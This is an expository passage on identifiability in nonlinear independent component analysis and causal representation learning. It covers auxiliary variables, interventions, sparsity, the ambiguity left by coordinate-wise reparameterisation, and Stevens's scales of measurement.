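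Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, refuted it with a version of the rotation. In their example, two latents are uniform on the square from −1 to 1. The map leaves every point farther than *c* from the centre where it is and rotates every other point, at distance *r* from the centre, by *a*(*r* − *c*) radians. This angle shrinks to zero at radius *c*, so the map is continuous. With *a* = 3.6 and *c* = 0.9, the point (0.4, 0) turns by −1.8 radians and lands at about (−0.09, −0.39). The latents are still uniform on the same square, but the map has mixed them inside the circle. Independent support doesn't rule this out because it restricts only the outline of the latent distribution, not its interior.

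Wang and Jordan then added an assumption about how the latents of two alternative representations may be related. Ghosh and colleagues object that identifiability theorems normally put conditions on the process that generates the data, and that it is unclear what the new assumption implies about that process. They also warn that ruling out the known counterexamples is not enough, since others may exist.

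### Auxiliary variables

Data from a second condition can reveal the radius-dependent rotation, as a second dataset revealed a fixed rotation of Gaussian sources under linear mixing. If the variance of *z*₁ rises while that of *z*₂ stays the same, the cloud of latent points is no longer round, and the rotation twists it into a spiral whose coordinates are dependent.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turn this into a general theorem. Alongside each observation *x*, we also observe an auxiliary variable *u*, such as a time segment or a class label. The latents must be independent given *u*, with a distribution of the form

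*p*(*z* | *u*) = ∏ᵢ [*Q*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ)/*Z*ᵢ(*u*)] exp[Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ) λᵢⱼ(*u*)].

This is an exponential family. The functions *T*ᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, are the same in every condition, and *u* changes only their weights λᵢⱼ. *Q*ᵢ is a fixed factor, and *Z*ᵢ makes the total probability equal 1. For a normal latent whose mean and variance both depend on *u*, the statistics are *z* and *z*², so each latent has *k* = 2 of them. If only the variance changes, *z*² is enough and *k* = 1.

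The mixing function may be any injective function, and the observations may contain additive noise that is independent of the latents. Without noise, the first half of the proof is short. Take the log-density of an observation and subtract its log-density under a reference condition *u*₀. As with the density ratios in the previous section, the distortion by the mixing function cancels, and so does *Q*ᵢ. What remains, apart from a constant, is

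Σᵢⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ) [λᵢⱼ(*u*) − λᵢⱼ(*u*₀)].

A second model that fits equally well must give the same value for every *x* and every *u*. With *n* latents there are *nk* statistics, so *nk* conditions besides the reference provide enough equations to solve for them, if the conditions differ in sufficiently varied ways. Two latents with changing means and variances, for example, require five conditions. The solution has the form

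*T*(*z*) = *A* *T̃*(*z̃*) + *c*,

where *z̃* and *T̃* are the second model's latents and statistics, *A* is an invertible matrix and *c* is a constant vector.

The ambiguity left by the unknown nonlinear mixing is now linear, but it applies to the statistics rather than the latents. Each statistic of one model may still be a weighted sum of statistics of several latents in the other model, so the coordinates are not yet separate.

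With two statistics per latent, the separation follows from a second constraint. When the latents are normal with changing means and variances, the linear relation requires *z̃*₁ to be a sum *a*(*z*₁) + *b*(*z*₂), where *a* and *b* are at most quadratic. It also requires *z̃*₁² to be a function of *z*₁ plus a function of *z*₂, so differentiating *z̃*₁² once by each latent must give zero everywhere. Since *z̃*₁² = (*a* + *b*)², that derivative is 2*a*′(*z*₁)*b*′(*z*₂). Therefore *a* or *b* is constant, and *z̃*₁ depends on a single true latent.

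Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general result for *k* ≥ 2 if the statistics are twice differentiable and the mixing function has all its second-order cross-derivatives. For *k* = 1, they require the mixing function to have continuous first derivatives and the statistics to be non-monotonic, as *z*² is. In both cases, *A* only permutes the latents and either rescales each latent's statistic, when *k* = 1, or mixes the statistics within each latent's block, when *k* ≥ 2.

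An important exception is when the latents are normal with fixed variances and only their means change between conditions. *A* then cannot be reduced to a permutation because, as in factor analysis, a model that applies the same rotation to the latents and their means in every condition fits the data equally well. Adding more conditions does not help if only the means differ.

How much distortion remains within a coordinate depends on what we know about the statistics. In the example with normal latents, *z̃*₁ and its square must both be at most quadratic in *z*₁, which is possible only if *z̃*₁ is a linear function of *z*₁ plus a constant. If the statistics are unknown, as in the general theorem, a different choice of statistics can compensate for a cube or another curved distortion of the latent. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in some of the simplest models, the theory recovers only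 the squares of the components, so 2 and −2 cannot be distinguished.

Khemakhem and colleagues also built a variational autoencoder with this conditional prior, the iVAE. They tested it on artificial data with five latents, five observed variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. The mean correlation coefficient between the iVAE's learned latents and the true ones was above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the latents. An earlier method, which trains a network to predict the segment from the observation, did almost as well on this data. It failed on data where a single observed variable was enough to identify the segment, because the network could then predict correctly without separating the latents.

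The guarantee does not cover discrete observations. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed in the published paper that it did, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations suggested that recovery may still be possible.

### Time series and limited data

In a time series, past values can take the place of a label. If two latents are independent processes, the present value of one must be independent of every past value of the other, so each time lag adds a constraint that Darmois's construction does not enforce. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that latents are identified up to order and monotonic transformations if their temporal dependence is strong enough and they are sufficiently non-Gaussian. The recovered values along each coordinate therefore keep their ranking, though it may be reversed.

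*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) considers systems whose causal mechanisms change gradually, such as a car entering a bend. The training data come from several labelled domains, each with a fixed mechanism. If these mechanisms differ enough, the latents are identified up to order and a strictly monotonic transformation of each. A second step estimates how the mechanisms are blended at each moment of a new recording, including blends absent from the training data. In experiments, the correlation between the estimated and true proportions reached 0.99. Fan and colleagues note that the estimates may distort the scale of the proportions unless their values at the boundaries are known, but that they preserve the timing and direction of changes.

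Research on how much data these theorems require in practice is still at an early stage. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) derives a sample size for the auxiliary-variable route that is proportional to the number of latents and to 1/ε², where ε is 1 minus the mean correlation coefficient. The more strongly the auxiliary variable changes the latents' distribution, the fewer samples the method needs.

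The simulations matched the predictions about the number of latents and the auxiliary variable, but not the one about precision. The error should fall in proportion to the sample size to the power −0.5. In the first configuration where it fell at all, the power was −0.0014, so ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 0.3 per cent. Jiang attributes this to imperfect training. Separately, there is a problem with the proof of the claim that no method can use fewer samples. The proof relies on distinguishing cases that differ only in the signs of the latents, but the mean correlation coefficient does not depend on signs, so a method could score perfectly without distinguishing those cases.

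### Interventions

Auxiliary variables help only if the latents are independent in each condition, which excludes latents that cause one another. The previous section used interventions to identify such latents, but its theorems assumed linear mixing or linear Gaussian relations between the latents. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. The mixing function may be any diffeomorphism onto the set of possible observations, and each latent may depend on its causes in any way.

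Take two latents, where *V*₁ causes *V*₂, and three environments: an ordinary one, one with a perfect intervention on *V*₁, and one with a perfect intervention on *V*₂. A rival model with latents *z*₁ and *z*₂ fits all three. Since both models are invertible, the true values are some smooth function of the rival's, *v* = ψ(*z*). Write *p* for the true densities, *q* for the rival's, and a tilde for a density after an intervention. *J* is the matrix of derivatives of ψ. Assume for now that the rival has the right intervention targets. The change-of-variables formula then gives

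ordinary: *q*₁(*z*₁) *q*₂(*z*₂ | *z*₁) = *p*₁(*v*₁) *p*₂(*v*₂ | *v*₁) |det *J*|

*V*₁ changed: *q̃*₁(*z*₁) *q*₂(*z*₂ | *z*₁) = *p̃*₁(*v*₁) *p*₂(*v*₂ | *v*₁) |det *J*|

*V*₂ changed: *q*₁(*z*₁) *q̃*₂(*z*₂) = *p*₁(*v*₁) *p̃*₂(*v*₂) |det *J*|.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the determinant and everything about the second latent:

*q̃*₁(*z*₁)/*q*₁(*z*₁) = *p̃*₁(*v*₁)/*p*₁(*v*₁).

The left side does not depend on *z*₂, so its derivative with respect to *z*₂ is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the right side is the slope of the ratio *p̃*₁/*p*₁ times ∂*v*₁/∂*z*₂. The theorem assumes that this slope is never zero, so ∂*v*₁/∂*z*₂ = 0 and *v*₁ is a function of *z*₁ alone. The assumption holds, for instance, if the intervention moves a normal latent's mean from 0 to 1, which makes the ratio exp(*v*₁ − ½).

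The third equation takes care of the other latent. Since *v*₁ depends only on *z*₁, the determinant is the product of ∂*v*₁/∂*z*₁ and ∂*v*₂/∂*z*₂, and the terms for the first latent cancel, leaving

*q̃*₂(*z*₂) = *p̃*₂(*v*₂) |∂*v*₂/∂*z*₂|.

For each fixed *z*₁, the map from *z*₂ to *v*₂ must turn the distribution *q̃*₂ into *p̃*₂. Only two smooth invertible maps of the line do this, an increasing one that preserves percentiles and a decreasing one that reverses them. The map cannot jump from one to the other as *z*₁ varies smoothly, so it is the same for every *z*₁, and ∂*v*₂/∂*z*₁ = 0. This step needs a perfect intervention because if *V*₂ still depended on *V*₁, the two distributions could vary with *z*₁, and so could the map.

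Both cross-derivatives are zero, so the rival's coordinates are separate transformations of the true ones. The rival must also have a causal link between its latents, because otherwise *z*₁ and *z*₂ would be independent, and so would *V*₁ and *V*₂.

### Unknown targets and the genericity condition

In practice the rival may have the targets the wrong way round, with an intervention on *z*₁ in the environment where *V*₂ was really changed. Dividing the densities then gives

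*q̃*₁(*z*₁)/*q*₁(*z*₁) = *p̃*₂(*v*₂)/*p*₂(*v*₂ | *v*₁).

The right side now involves both true latents, so differentiating no longer separates them. But in the environment where *V*₁ was really changed, this rival has an intervention on *z*₂, which leaves the distribution of *z*₁ as it was. The ratio on the left depends only on *z*₁, so it must have the same distribution there as in the ordinary environment. Because the two ratios are equal, the intervention on *V*₁ would also have to leave the distribution of the ratio on the right unchanged.

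The genericity condition rules this out by requiring that, for some continuous function φ, the average of φ(*p̃*₂/*p*₂) differs between the two environments. A linear φ never satisfies this, because the ratio averages 1 in both environments, but φ(*x*) = *x*² often does.

The condition can fail by coincidence. Let *V*₁ be normal with variance 1, let *V*₂ equal *V*₁ plus standard normal noise, and let the intervention on *V*₂ replace it with a standard normal variable. If the other intervention moves the mean of *V*₁ from 1 to −1, the ratio's distribution does not change, because it depends on *V*₁ only through *V*₁². Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that mechanisms chosen independently of one another would not normally produce such a coincidence.

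The number of ways to misassign the targets grows quickly with the number of latents. With one intervention on each of *n* latents, it is *n*! − 1, which is 119 for five latents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per latent is still enough under suitable genericity conditions. Their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each latent, and researchers must know which two datasets share a target, though not what that target is. Such a pair of datasets might come from running the same experiment at two settings.

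Pairs of interventions on the same latent solve the problem of misassigned targets because both interventions cut the latent off from its causes. The ratio of the two densities then depends on that latent alone, and the rival's ratio also depends on only one coordinate. Differentiating with respect to any other coordinate gives zero, as in the aligned case above. The ordinary environment is no longer needed, but the two interventions must differ everywhere. If, for several latents, the two interventions give the same density over some region, a map like the radius-dependent rotation can mix those latents there.

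The latents are then identified up to their order, within the limits set by the causal graph, and a separate transformation of each one. Further interventional data cannot reduce this ambiguity, as the next section explains, but the ambiguity does not affect the strength of the causal influences.

### An experiment with 50 processes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-latent theorem on 50 randomly generated processes. The latents had linear Gaussian mechanisms, and a three-layer neural network mixed them into two observed variables. For each process they fitted separate generative models with the correct graph and targets, the wrong graph, or the wrong targets.

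In most cases, the correct model gave the highest likelihood to held-out data. It was also the only model whose mean correlation coefficients were close to 1. The fit can therefore help choose the graph and the targets, although a wrong model sometimes fit best. In a further test with three latents and one intervention on each, the fit generally identified the right targets when the causal order was given, which agrees with the conjecture.

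The experiment used simulated data that met most of the theorem's requirements, including a known number of latents. It also required trying every combination of graph and targets, which becomes infeasible even for a moderate number of latents.

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) study what can still be recovered without perfect interventions. Their data come from many environments, and the causal mechanisms change across these in sufficiently varied ways. They model the latents as a network that links any two that remain dependent when all the others are known. Among the models that fit the data, they choose one with the fewest links.

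In this setting each recovered coordinate may mix a latent with its "intimate neighbours", the neighbours that have links to all its other neighbours. In a causal chain *Z*₁ → *Z*₂ → *Z*₃, the two neighbours of *Z*₂ have no link to each other, so neither is intimate, and *Z*₂ is recovered up to a transformation of *Z*₂ alone. *Z*₁ has only one neighbour, *Z*₂, which therefore counts as intimate, so the coordinate for *Z*₁ may mix the two. The same applies to *Z*₃. Even this small example requires nine environments. Zhang and colleagues show that some latents can be recovered separately without perfect interventions, but which ones depends on the causal structure.

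### Sparse dependence of observations on latents

The remaining approach restricts the mixing function and needs no labels, interventions or time order. Such a restriction can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of a smooth mixing function is orthogonal everywhere, the function must be affine, so this restriction rules out all nonlinear mixing.

Zheng and colleagues instead limit which latents affect which observed variables. Their condition, structural sparsity, requires that for every latent there is a set of observed variables that have this latent, and no other, in common. Formally, let *F*ᵢ be the set of latents that affect observed variable *i*. For each latent *k* there must be a set *C*ₖ of observed variables such that

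⋂ *F*ᵢ = {*k*}, taken over all *i* in *C*ₖ.

Suppose *x*₁ depends on *s*₁ and *s*₂, *x*₂ on *s*₂ and *s*₃, and *x*₃ on *s*₁ and *s*₃. Then *x*₁ and *x*₃ share only *s*₁, *x*₁ and *x*₂ share only *s*₂, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ share only *s*₃, so the condition holds even though every observed variable mixes two latents. With two latents and two observed variables, the condition allows no mixing.

The theorem also assumes independent latents, a smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse, and derivatives that vary enough across the latent space. The learned model must have no more pairs in which an observed variable depends on a latent than the true model has. Under these conditions, the latents are identified up to order and a separate invertible transformation of each. Each latent may have a distribution of any form.

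This works because blending the latents usually creates additional dependences. If *x*₁ = *s*₁ and *x*₂ = *s*₂, each observed variable depends on one latent. After a 45-degree rotation of the latents, each observed variable depends on both, so the model has four dependences instead of two. The same idea can resolve the rotation that factor analysis leaves undetermined, because two models that fit the test scores equally well may differ in how sparse their matrices are. Assuming a mixture distribution for the latents can also make them identifiable without labels, as the section on discrete latent variables explains.

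In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, a method that penalised dense dependence recovered the latents better than a baseline without structural constraints. The baseline got worse as the number of latents increased, while the penalised method remained stable. On images of triangles, the penalised method found four coordinates that seemed to control rotation, width, height and grey level. The triangle result is weaker evidence for the theorem, because a pixel inside a triangle depends on the grey level as well as the shape, and the comparison was visual.

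The condition is plausible when each measurement depends on only a few causes. Zheng and colleagues give the example of recording animals in a safari park, where microphones far apart pick up different animals. If the microphones are close together, each one records nearly every animal and the condition fails. It also fails for the images of the disc. Every pixel the disc can reach depends on both its position and its brightness, so no set of pixels has only position or only brightness in common.

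## Why the remaining ambiguity cannot be removed

The theorems so far identify the latent coordinates only up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. For nonparametric models, neither a better proof nor more interventions can remove this ambiguity, because another model can transform each coordinate by any smooth invertible map, undo the transformation inside the mixing function, and reproduce every observed distribution exactly, including those after interventions.

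### The absorption argument

Suppose a model has latents *v* and mixing function *f*. Applying a smooth invertible map φᵢ to each latent gives a second model, with latents *z*ᵢ = φᵢ(*v*ᵢ) and mixing function *f* ∘ φ⁻¹. Like Models A and B of the disc, the two models produce the same observations, so they also produce the same datasets under every condition.

The rival is a legitimate competitor only if the assumptions allow it, which requires three premises:

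1. If *f* is an allowed mixing function, so is *f* ∘ φ⁻¹.
2. If the distribution of *v* is allowed, so is the distribution of φ(*v*).
3. The assumptions specify an intervention by which latent it changes, not by the value or distribution it gives to that latent.

The premises about mixing functions and latent distributions place φ in both sets of Xi and Bloem-Reddy's rule, *T*(*F*) and *T*(*P*). The premise about interventions is needed for experimental data. Suppose a technician sets the disc's brightness to 0.5. A model that stores the brightness itself sets its coordinate to 0.5, while a model that stores the cube of the brightness sets its coordinate to 0.125. If we know only that the technician changed the brightness and left the position alone, both models are acceptable. If we also know the value 0.5 and require the model's coordinate to match it, the model that stores the cube is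 ruled out. A later section covers such ways of fixing a scale.

### Every intervention has a counterpart

Proposition 3.1 of von Kügelgen and colleagues makes the argument precise for nonparametric models. If a representation *z* differs from the latents *v* only by a relabelling and a separate transformation of each coordinate, then for every intervention on some of the latents, there is an intervention on only the corresponding coordinates of *z* that produces the same distribution of observations.

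The proof works with mechanisms. A latent's mechanism is its probability density given its direct causes, *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ | *v*_pa(i)), where pa(*i*) stands for those causes. Write ψᵢ for the inverse of φᵢ, and leave out the relabelling. The change-of-variables formula gives the rival's mechanism as

*q*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ | *z*_pa(i)) = *p*ᵢ(ψᵢ(*z*ᵢ) | ψ_pa(i)(*z*_pa(i))) |ψᵢ′(*z*ᵢ)|.

The right side involves only the true mechanism of the same latent, because the determinant for a coordinate-wise map is a product of single derivatives, one for each mechanism. If an intervention replaces *p*ᵢ with *p̃*ᵢ, putting *p̃*ᵢ into the formula gives the rival's new mechanism, and the rival's other mechanisms don't change.

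For example, suppose the disc's brightness now depends on its position. The program picks *p* uniformly between 1 and 4, and then *b* uniformly between *p*/10 and *p*/5. The rival stores *z*₁ = *p*³ and *z*₂ = *b*². An experimenter then replaces the brightness mechanism, so that *b* is uniform between 0.2 and 1 regardless of position. In the rival, *z*₂ then has the density 0.625/√*z*₂ between 0.04 and 1. This density does not depend on *z*₁, so the change is also a perfect intervention on brightness alone in the rival. Any further intervention, soft or perfect, on one latent or on both, would likewise have a counterpart in the rival.

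The conditions of the two-latent theorem in the previous section do not exclude the rival model either. They concern the ratio of a latent's density after an intervention to its density before. The factor |ψᵢ′| cancels from this ratio, which therefore has the same value in both models for every observation. Its slope is multiplied by ψᵢ′, which is never zero, and the averages in the genericity condition are the same in both models.

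A blend of the latents generally has no such counterpart. If both coordinates depended on both position and brightness, an intervention on the brightness mechanism alone would usually change the mechanisms of both coordinates. Interventions can therefore separate the coordinates, but they cannot undo a nonlinear distortion of an individual coordinate.

The order of the latents is arbitrary for a similar reason, as long as the causal graph is relabelled to match. In a chain, each latent can be distinguished by its position in the graph, but if *V*₁ and *V*₂ both cause *V*₃ and there are no other links, the positions of *V*₁ and *V*₂ are interchangeable.

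### When only the scale remains

If mixing must be linear, the premise about mixing functions fails for every curved transformation, because the rival model's mixing function would have to undo the curve before multiplying by the matrix, and so would not be linear. A linear map that acts on each coordinate separately can only multiply it by a constant, and a change to the matrix can compensate for any such constant, as in independent component analysis.

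Squires and colleagues state this using two matrices. *H* turns an observation into latent values, and *B*ₖ turns the latent values in context *k* into their independent noise terms. The covariances of the observations determine only the product *H*ᵀ*B*ₖᵀ*B*ₖ*H*. Replacing *H* with Λ⁻¹*H* and *B*ₖ with *B*ₖΛ leaves this product unchanged for any diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries. Their Proposition 2 shows that any reordering of the latents that keeps causes on the same side of their effects also gives a valid solution. Scale is not part of the proposition because the paper has already fixed it by convention.

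Buchholz and colleagues note in their Remark 2 that recovery up to order and scale is also the best possible result in their model, but there it is the Gaussian latents that rule out curved transformations, since the nonlinear mixing function could absorb them. The table compares the models:

| Model | Can the mixing function absorb a curve? | Do the allowed latent distributions permit it? | Ambiguity within a coordinate |
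|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | No | Yes | Sign and scale |
| Linear causal model of Squires and colleagues | No | Only for a latent without causes or effects | Scale |
| Linear Gaussian latents of Buchholz and colleagues | Yes | No | Scale |
| Nonparametric model of von Kügelgen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Any smooth invertible transformation |

### How many interventions are necessary

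With too few interventions, the data do not determine even the separate coordinates. Squires and colleagues prove that *d* latents can require *d* perfect interventions, in addition to the ordinary context. Their proof considers a latent *z*₁ that has causes but no effects and that no intervention targets. The equation for *z*₁ is then the same in every context, so its noise term is always the same weighted sum of *z*₁ and its causes. A rival model can use this noise term as a latent in place of *z*₁. In the earlier example with *z*₁ = −*z*₂ + ε₁, the rival model's coordinate is *z*₁ + *z*₂. This new latent has no causal links to the other latents, so the data determine neither *z*₁ nor its place in the graph.

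This is a worst case, and it depends on which latent lacks an intervention. If *z*₂ causes *z*₁ and the only intervention targets *z*₁, the difference between the two precision matrices has rank two, which reveals the target and the direction of the causal link. But Squires and colleagues report preliminary computations suggesting that the mixing matrix and the causal weights remain undetermined. If researchers could observe the variables directly, they would need *d* − 1 interventions in the worst case, one fewer than when they are latent.

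Nonlinear mixing does not reduce the number of interventions needed. Buchholz and colleagues add that *d* − 2 interventions are too few even for recovery up to a linear map. It is not known whether *d* − 1 would be enough for that weaker result.

The lower limit of *d* interventions also applies to nonparametric models, since a wider family still contains the linear models that the data cannot distinguish. The general theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues uses 2*d* interventions in known pairs. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to know the pairs if an ordinary dataset is available, but still uses two interventions per latent. For three latents, the minimum is therefore between three and six interventions.

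### What soft interventions leave mixed

Soft interventions, which do not cut a latent off from its causes, leave more ambiguity than perfect interventions, and adding more soft interventions does not always reduce it.

The worst soft interventions for identifiability change only the noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the noise terms could then replace the causal latents, as in the earlier example with two latents.

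Changing the causal weights removes this particular rival but not all of them. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, illustrate the problem with a chain *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃. Their rival keeps *z*₁ and *z*₂ but replaces *z*₃ with *v*₃ = *z*₂ + *z*₃. Its mixing function subtracts *z*₂ again before producing the observation. If *z*₃ = *az*₂ + ε₃, then *v*₃ = (*a* + 1)*z*₂ + ε₃, so the rival has the same causal graph and a different weight:

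| Environment | Weight of *z*₂ in the equation for *z*₃ | Weight of *z*₂ in the equation for *v*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| Soft intervention | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Almost perfect intervention | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Perfect intervention | 0 | 1 |

In the first three environments, each model contains an ordinary causal link whose strength has changed. Only the perfect intervention distinguishes the models, because *v*₃ still depends on *z*₂ afterward, and a perfect intervention on *v*₃ would have removed that dependence. The ambiguity does not shrink even when soft interventions come arbitrarily close to perfect ones. The argument also covers nonlinear causal effects, since adding *z*₂ to any function of *z*₂ and ε₃ gives another function of *z*₂ and ε₃.

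The middle latent is harder to replace. Suppose a rival model replaces *z*₂ with *v*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and keeps *z*₃. Then *z*₃ = *av*₂ − *az*₁ + ε₃, which requires a direct link from *z*₁ to *z*₃ that the chain does not have. Replacing *z*₃ with *z*₃ + *az*₁ would remove the link in one environment. But the rival model's latents must be the same functions of the observations in every environment, so the link would return in any environment where an intervention changed *a*.

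The rival with the extra link is acceptable under some assumptions about the environments, including those of Squires and colleagues, who assume one soft intervention per latent. Each recovered coordinate may then be a weighted sum of a latent and any of its ancestors (its causes, their causes and so on). The ancestor relations are still recoverable, because *z*₁ is an ancestor of *z*₃ with or without the extra link. Squires and colleagues also construct the opposite case, where the rival lacks a true direct link. They start with a chain plus a link from the first latent to the last, and mix the latents so that this link is absent both before and after the intervention.

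Jin and Syrgkanis require the causal weights to vary in every possible direction, which excludes the rival with the extra link. The rival's weights of *v*₂ and *z*₁ are *a* and −*a*, which always sum to zero, so they vary only along a single line. With this requirement, the whole causal graph can be recovered, and a coordinate can mix a latent only with the latents that *surround* it. One latent surrounds another if it directly causes the other and everything the other directly causes.

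In the chain, *z*₂ surrounds *z*₃ because *z*₃ has no effects that *z*₂ would also have to cause. *z*₁ does not surround *z*₂ because it does not directly cause *z*₃, which is an effect of *z*₂. If we add a direct link from *z*₁ to *z*₃, *z*₁ surrounds both other latents, and then only *z*₁ is recoverable without mixing. More generally, if a latent has no effects, all its direct causes surround it. Such a latent is therefore always ambiguous under soft interventions, unless it has no causes either.

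Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is tight. For every model that satisfies their conditions, not just in the worst case, there is another that also satisfies them and fits the data equally well, but in which every coordinate depends on all the latents that surround the one it represents. This holds for both linear and nonparametric models, even if every environment is a soft intervention on a single latent.

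Reaching even this limit can take many interventions. In a linear model, the weights of a latent with *m* direct causes can vary in every direction only if there are at least *m* + 1 versions of its mechanism. If each soft intervention changes just one latent, the number of interventions needed in the worst case therefore grows with the square of the number of latents. Far fewer environments are needed if each one changes all the mechanisms at once. Jin and Syrgkanis show that *d* such environments are enough when mixing is linear and the noise terms have different distributions, at most one of them Gaussian. Varici and colleagues show that, with linear mixing and sufficiently nonlinear causal effects, one soft intervention per latent is enough to reach the same limit.

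### More data of the same kind

More data would not remove the ambiguity, because all these arguments already assume unlimited data from every environment. A larger sample brings an estimate closer to the set of equivalent solutions but does not help choose among them.

Simulations by Jin and Syrgkanis illustrate the difference. Their algorithm recovered the full causal graph in about 80 per cent of randomly generated linear models. One measure of its error ignored any mixing with surrounding latents, and the other compared each recovered coordinate with the true latent alone. Averaged over the latents in each model, the first error had a median below 1 per cent. Among 500 latents from five-latent models, the two errors were equal and small for most. For the rest, the second error was typically much larger than the first, and often close to its maximum of 1. The algorithm had recovered almost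 everything that the data could determine, but some of its coordinates were nearly unrelated to the latents they were supposed to represent.

These large errors come from the algorithm's last step, which returns a direction in the data that satisfies all the constraints. For a latent with surrounding causes, many directions do. The theory allows any non-zero vector among them, and in practice the algorithm uses a numerical rule to choose one. Jin and Syrgkanis suggest that this rule sometimes picks a direction at right angles to the true one.

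### Training that favours one solution

Training a neural network also selects one solution among many. The architecture, starting weights and any penalty on large weights may all favour some solutions over others, so separate training runs might return the same latent values even though the data allow infinitely many alternatives. One could take this agreement as a sign that the values are real.

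The scaling convention of Squires and colleagues, which sets the largest entry in each row of *H* to 1, makes the latent values repeatable, but they still depend on the units of the measurements. Suppose there are two latents and two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one latent is *z* = *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, with *x*₁ in metres. Every analyst who follows the convention gets the same values. If the laboratory starts recording *x*₁ in centimetres, the same combination becomes 0.01*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. The largest entry is now 0.5, so the convention doubles the whole row, and every value of the latent doubles with it.

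The same problem affects any training method, however elaborate its criteria for choosing a solution. If Models A and B of the disc are two real programs, a method that always selects the same solution will return the same position coordinate for both, so its values can match those of at most one program.

Believing a solution because it is simpler, as scientists often do with theories, requires assuming that the data came from a process whose mixing function or latent distribution is simple in the sense that the training method prefers. If that assumption is true, it can exclude the rival solutions by violating one of the first two premises. The images cannot confirm it, because they are equally likely under both programs, and neither can agreement among any number of training runs.

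## What equivalent representations agree on

Models A and B of the disc assign different values to nearly every image, but in both, the position coordinate for image 2 lies between those for images 1 and 3. The step from image 1 to image 2 equals the step from image 2 to image 3 only in Model A.

A statement about latent values is meaningful, in the technical sense, if it is true in every member of the equivalence class or false in every member. The statement that the steps are equal is not meaningful, because its truth depends on which model we fit.

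### Scales of measurement

Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensations such as loudness, and its 19 members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that the real dispute was about the meaning of "measurement". His solution was to classify scales by the transformations that leave them able to do their job:

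| Scale | Permitted transformations | Example | What the numbers can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Greater or less |
| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Equal differences |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* positive | Length, weight | Equal ratios |

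Stevens writes that if a scale still serves its purpose after we cube its values, "it is not even an interval scale". Model B's position coordinate is the cube of Model A's, and both models fit the images equally well, so by this test the disc's position coordinate is at best ordinal.

The same test applies to statistics. Over all the images, the median position coordinate is 2.5 in Model A and 15.6 in Model B, and both values stand for a disc 2.5 cm from the edge. The mean is 2.5 in Model A, which also stands for 2.5 cm, but 21.25 in Model B, which stands for 2.77 cm. Stevens observes that order-preserving transformations never change which item is at the median, but generally only linear ones keep the same item at the mean.

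Later theorists applied the test to whole statements. Open Measure, a reference site on measurement, quotes the definition by Marcus-Roberts and Roberts (1987), under which a statement is meaningful if admissible transformations of its scales never change whether it is true. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* repeats Roberts's example of a statement that is meaningful but false, a person's claim to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo, which is false in every unit. The statement that one temperature is twice another is not meaningful in this sense, because 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

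Statisticians have long disputed how much this should restrict data analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise software designers for using Stevens's scales as a guide to statistical methods. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. Adams and colleagues offer a better criterion, judging a statistic by the statements people make about it. For example, averaging Model B's coordinate is fine as long as nobody concludes that the average disc is 2.77 cm from the edge.

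Dzhafarov shows in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that any unambiguous statement can be made meaningful by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. The truth of "today is twice as warm as yesterday" depends on whether we measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but "today is twice as far above the freezing point of water as yesterday" has the same truth value in both. For a latent variable, it is difficult to find a reference point comparable to the freezing point of water.

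### Order survives, up to reversal

A coordinate-wise reparameterisation can apply any continuous invertible function to a coordinate, but every such function either preserves the order of the values or reverses it. Suppose *h* is such a function on an interval, and *a* < *b* < *c*. If *h*(*b*) were larger than both *h*(*a*) and *h*(*c*), we could choose a number *y* below *h*(*b*) but above the other two. Since *h* is continuous, it would equal *y* somewhere between *a* and *b* and again between *b* and *c*, so it would not be invertible. The same argument rules out *h*(*b*) being smaller than both. Therefore *h*(*b*) always lies between *h*(*a*) and *h*(*c*), which means that *h* either increases everywhere or decreases everywhere.

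A coordinate identified up to a strictly increasing or decreasing function is an ordinal scale with an unknown direction. Stevens allowed only increasing functions for ordinal scales because the direction is known when people rank things such as minerals by hardness. With a latent coordinate, we can say that one image lies between two others, but not which of those two ranks higher.

Each coordinate can be reversed separately, so the sign of a correlation between two latents is not meaningful. The size of their rank correlation is meaningful, because increasing functions don't change ranks, so it is the same in every equivalent model. Stevens nevertheless put rank correlation under interval scales, on the grounds that it treats successive ranks as equally spaced.

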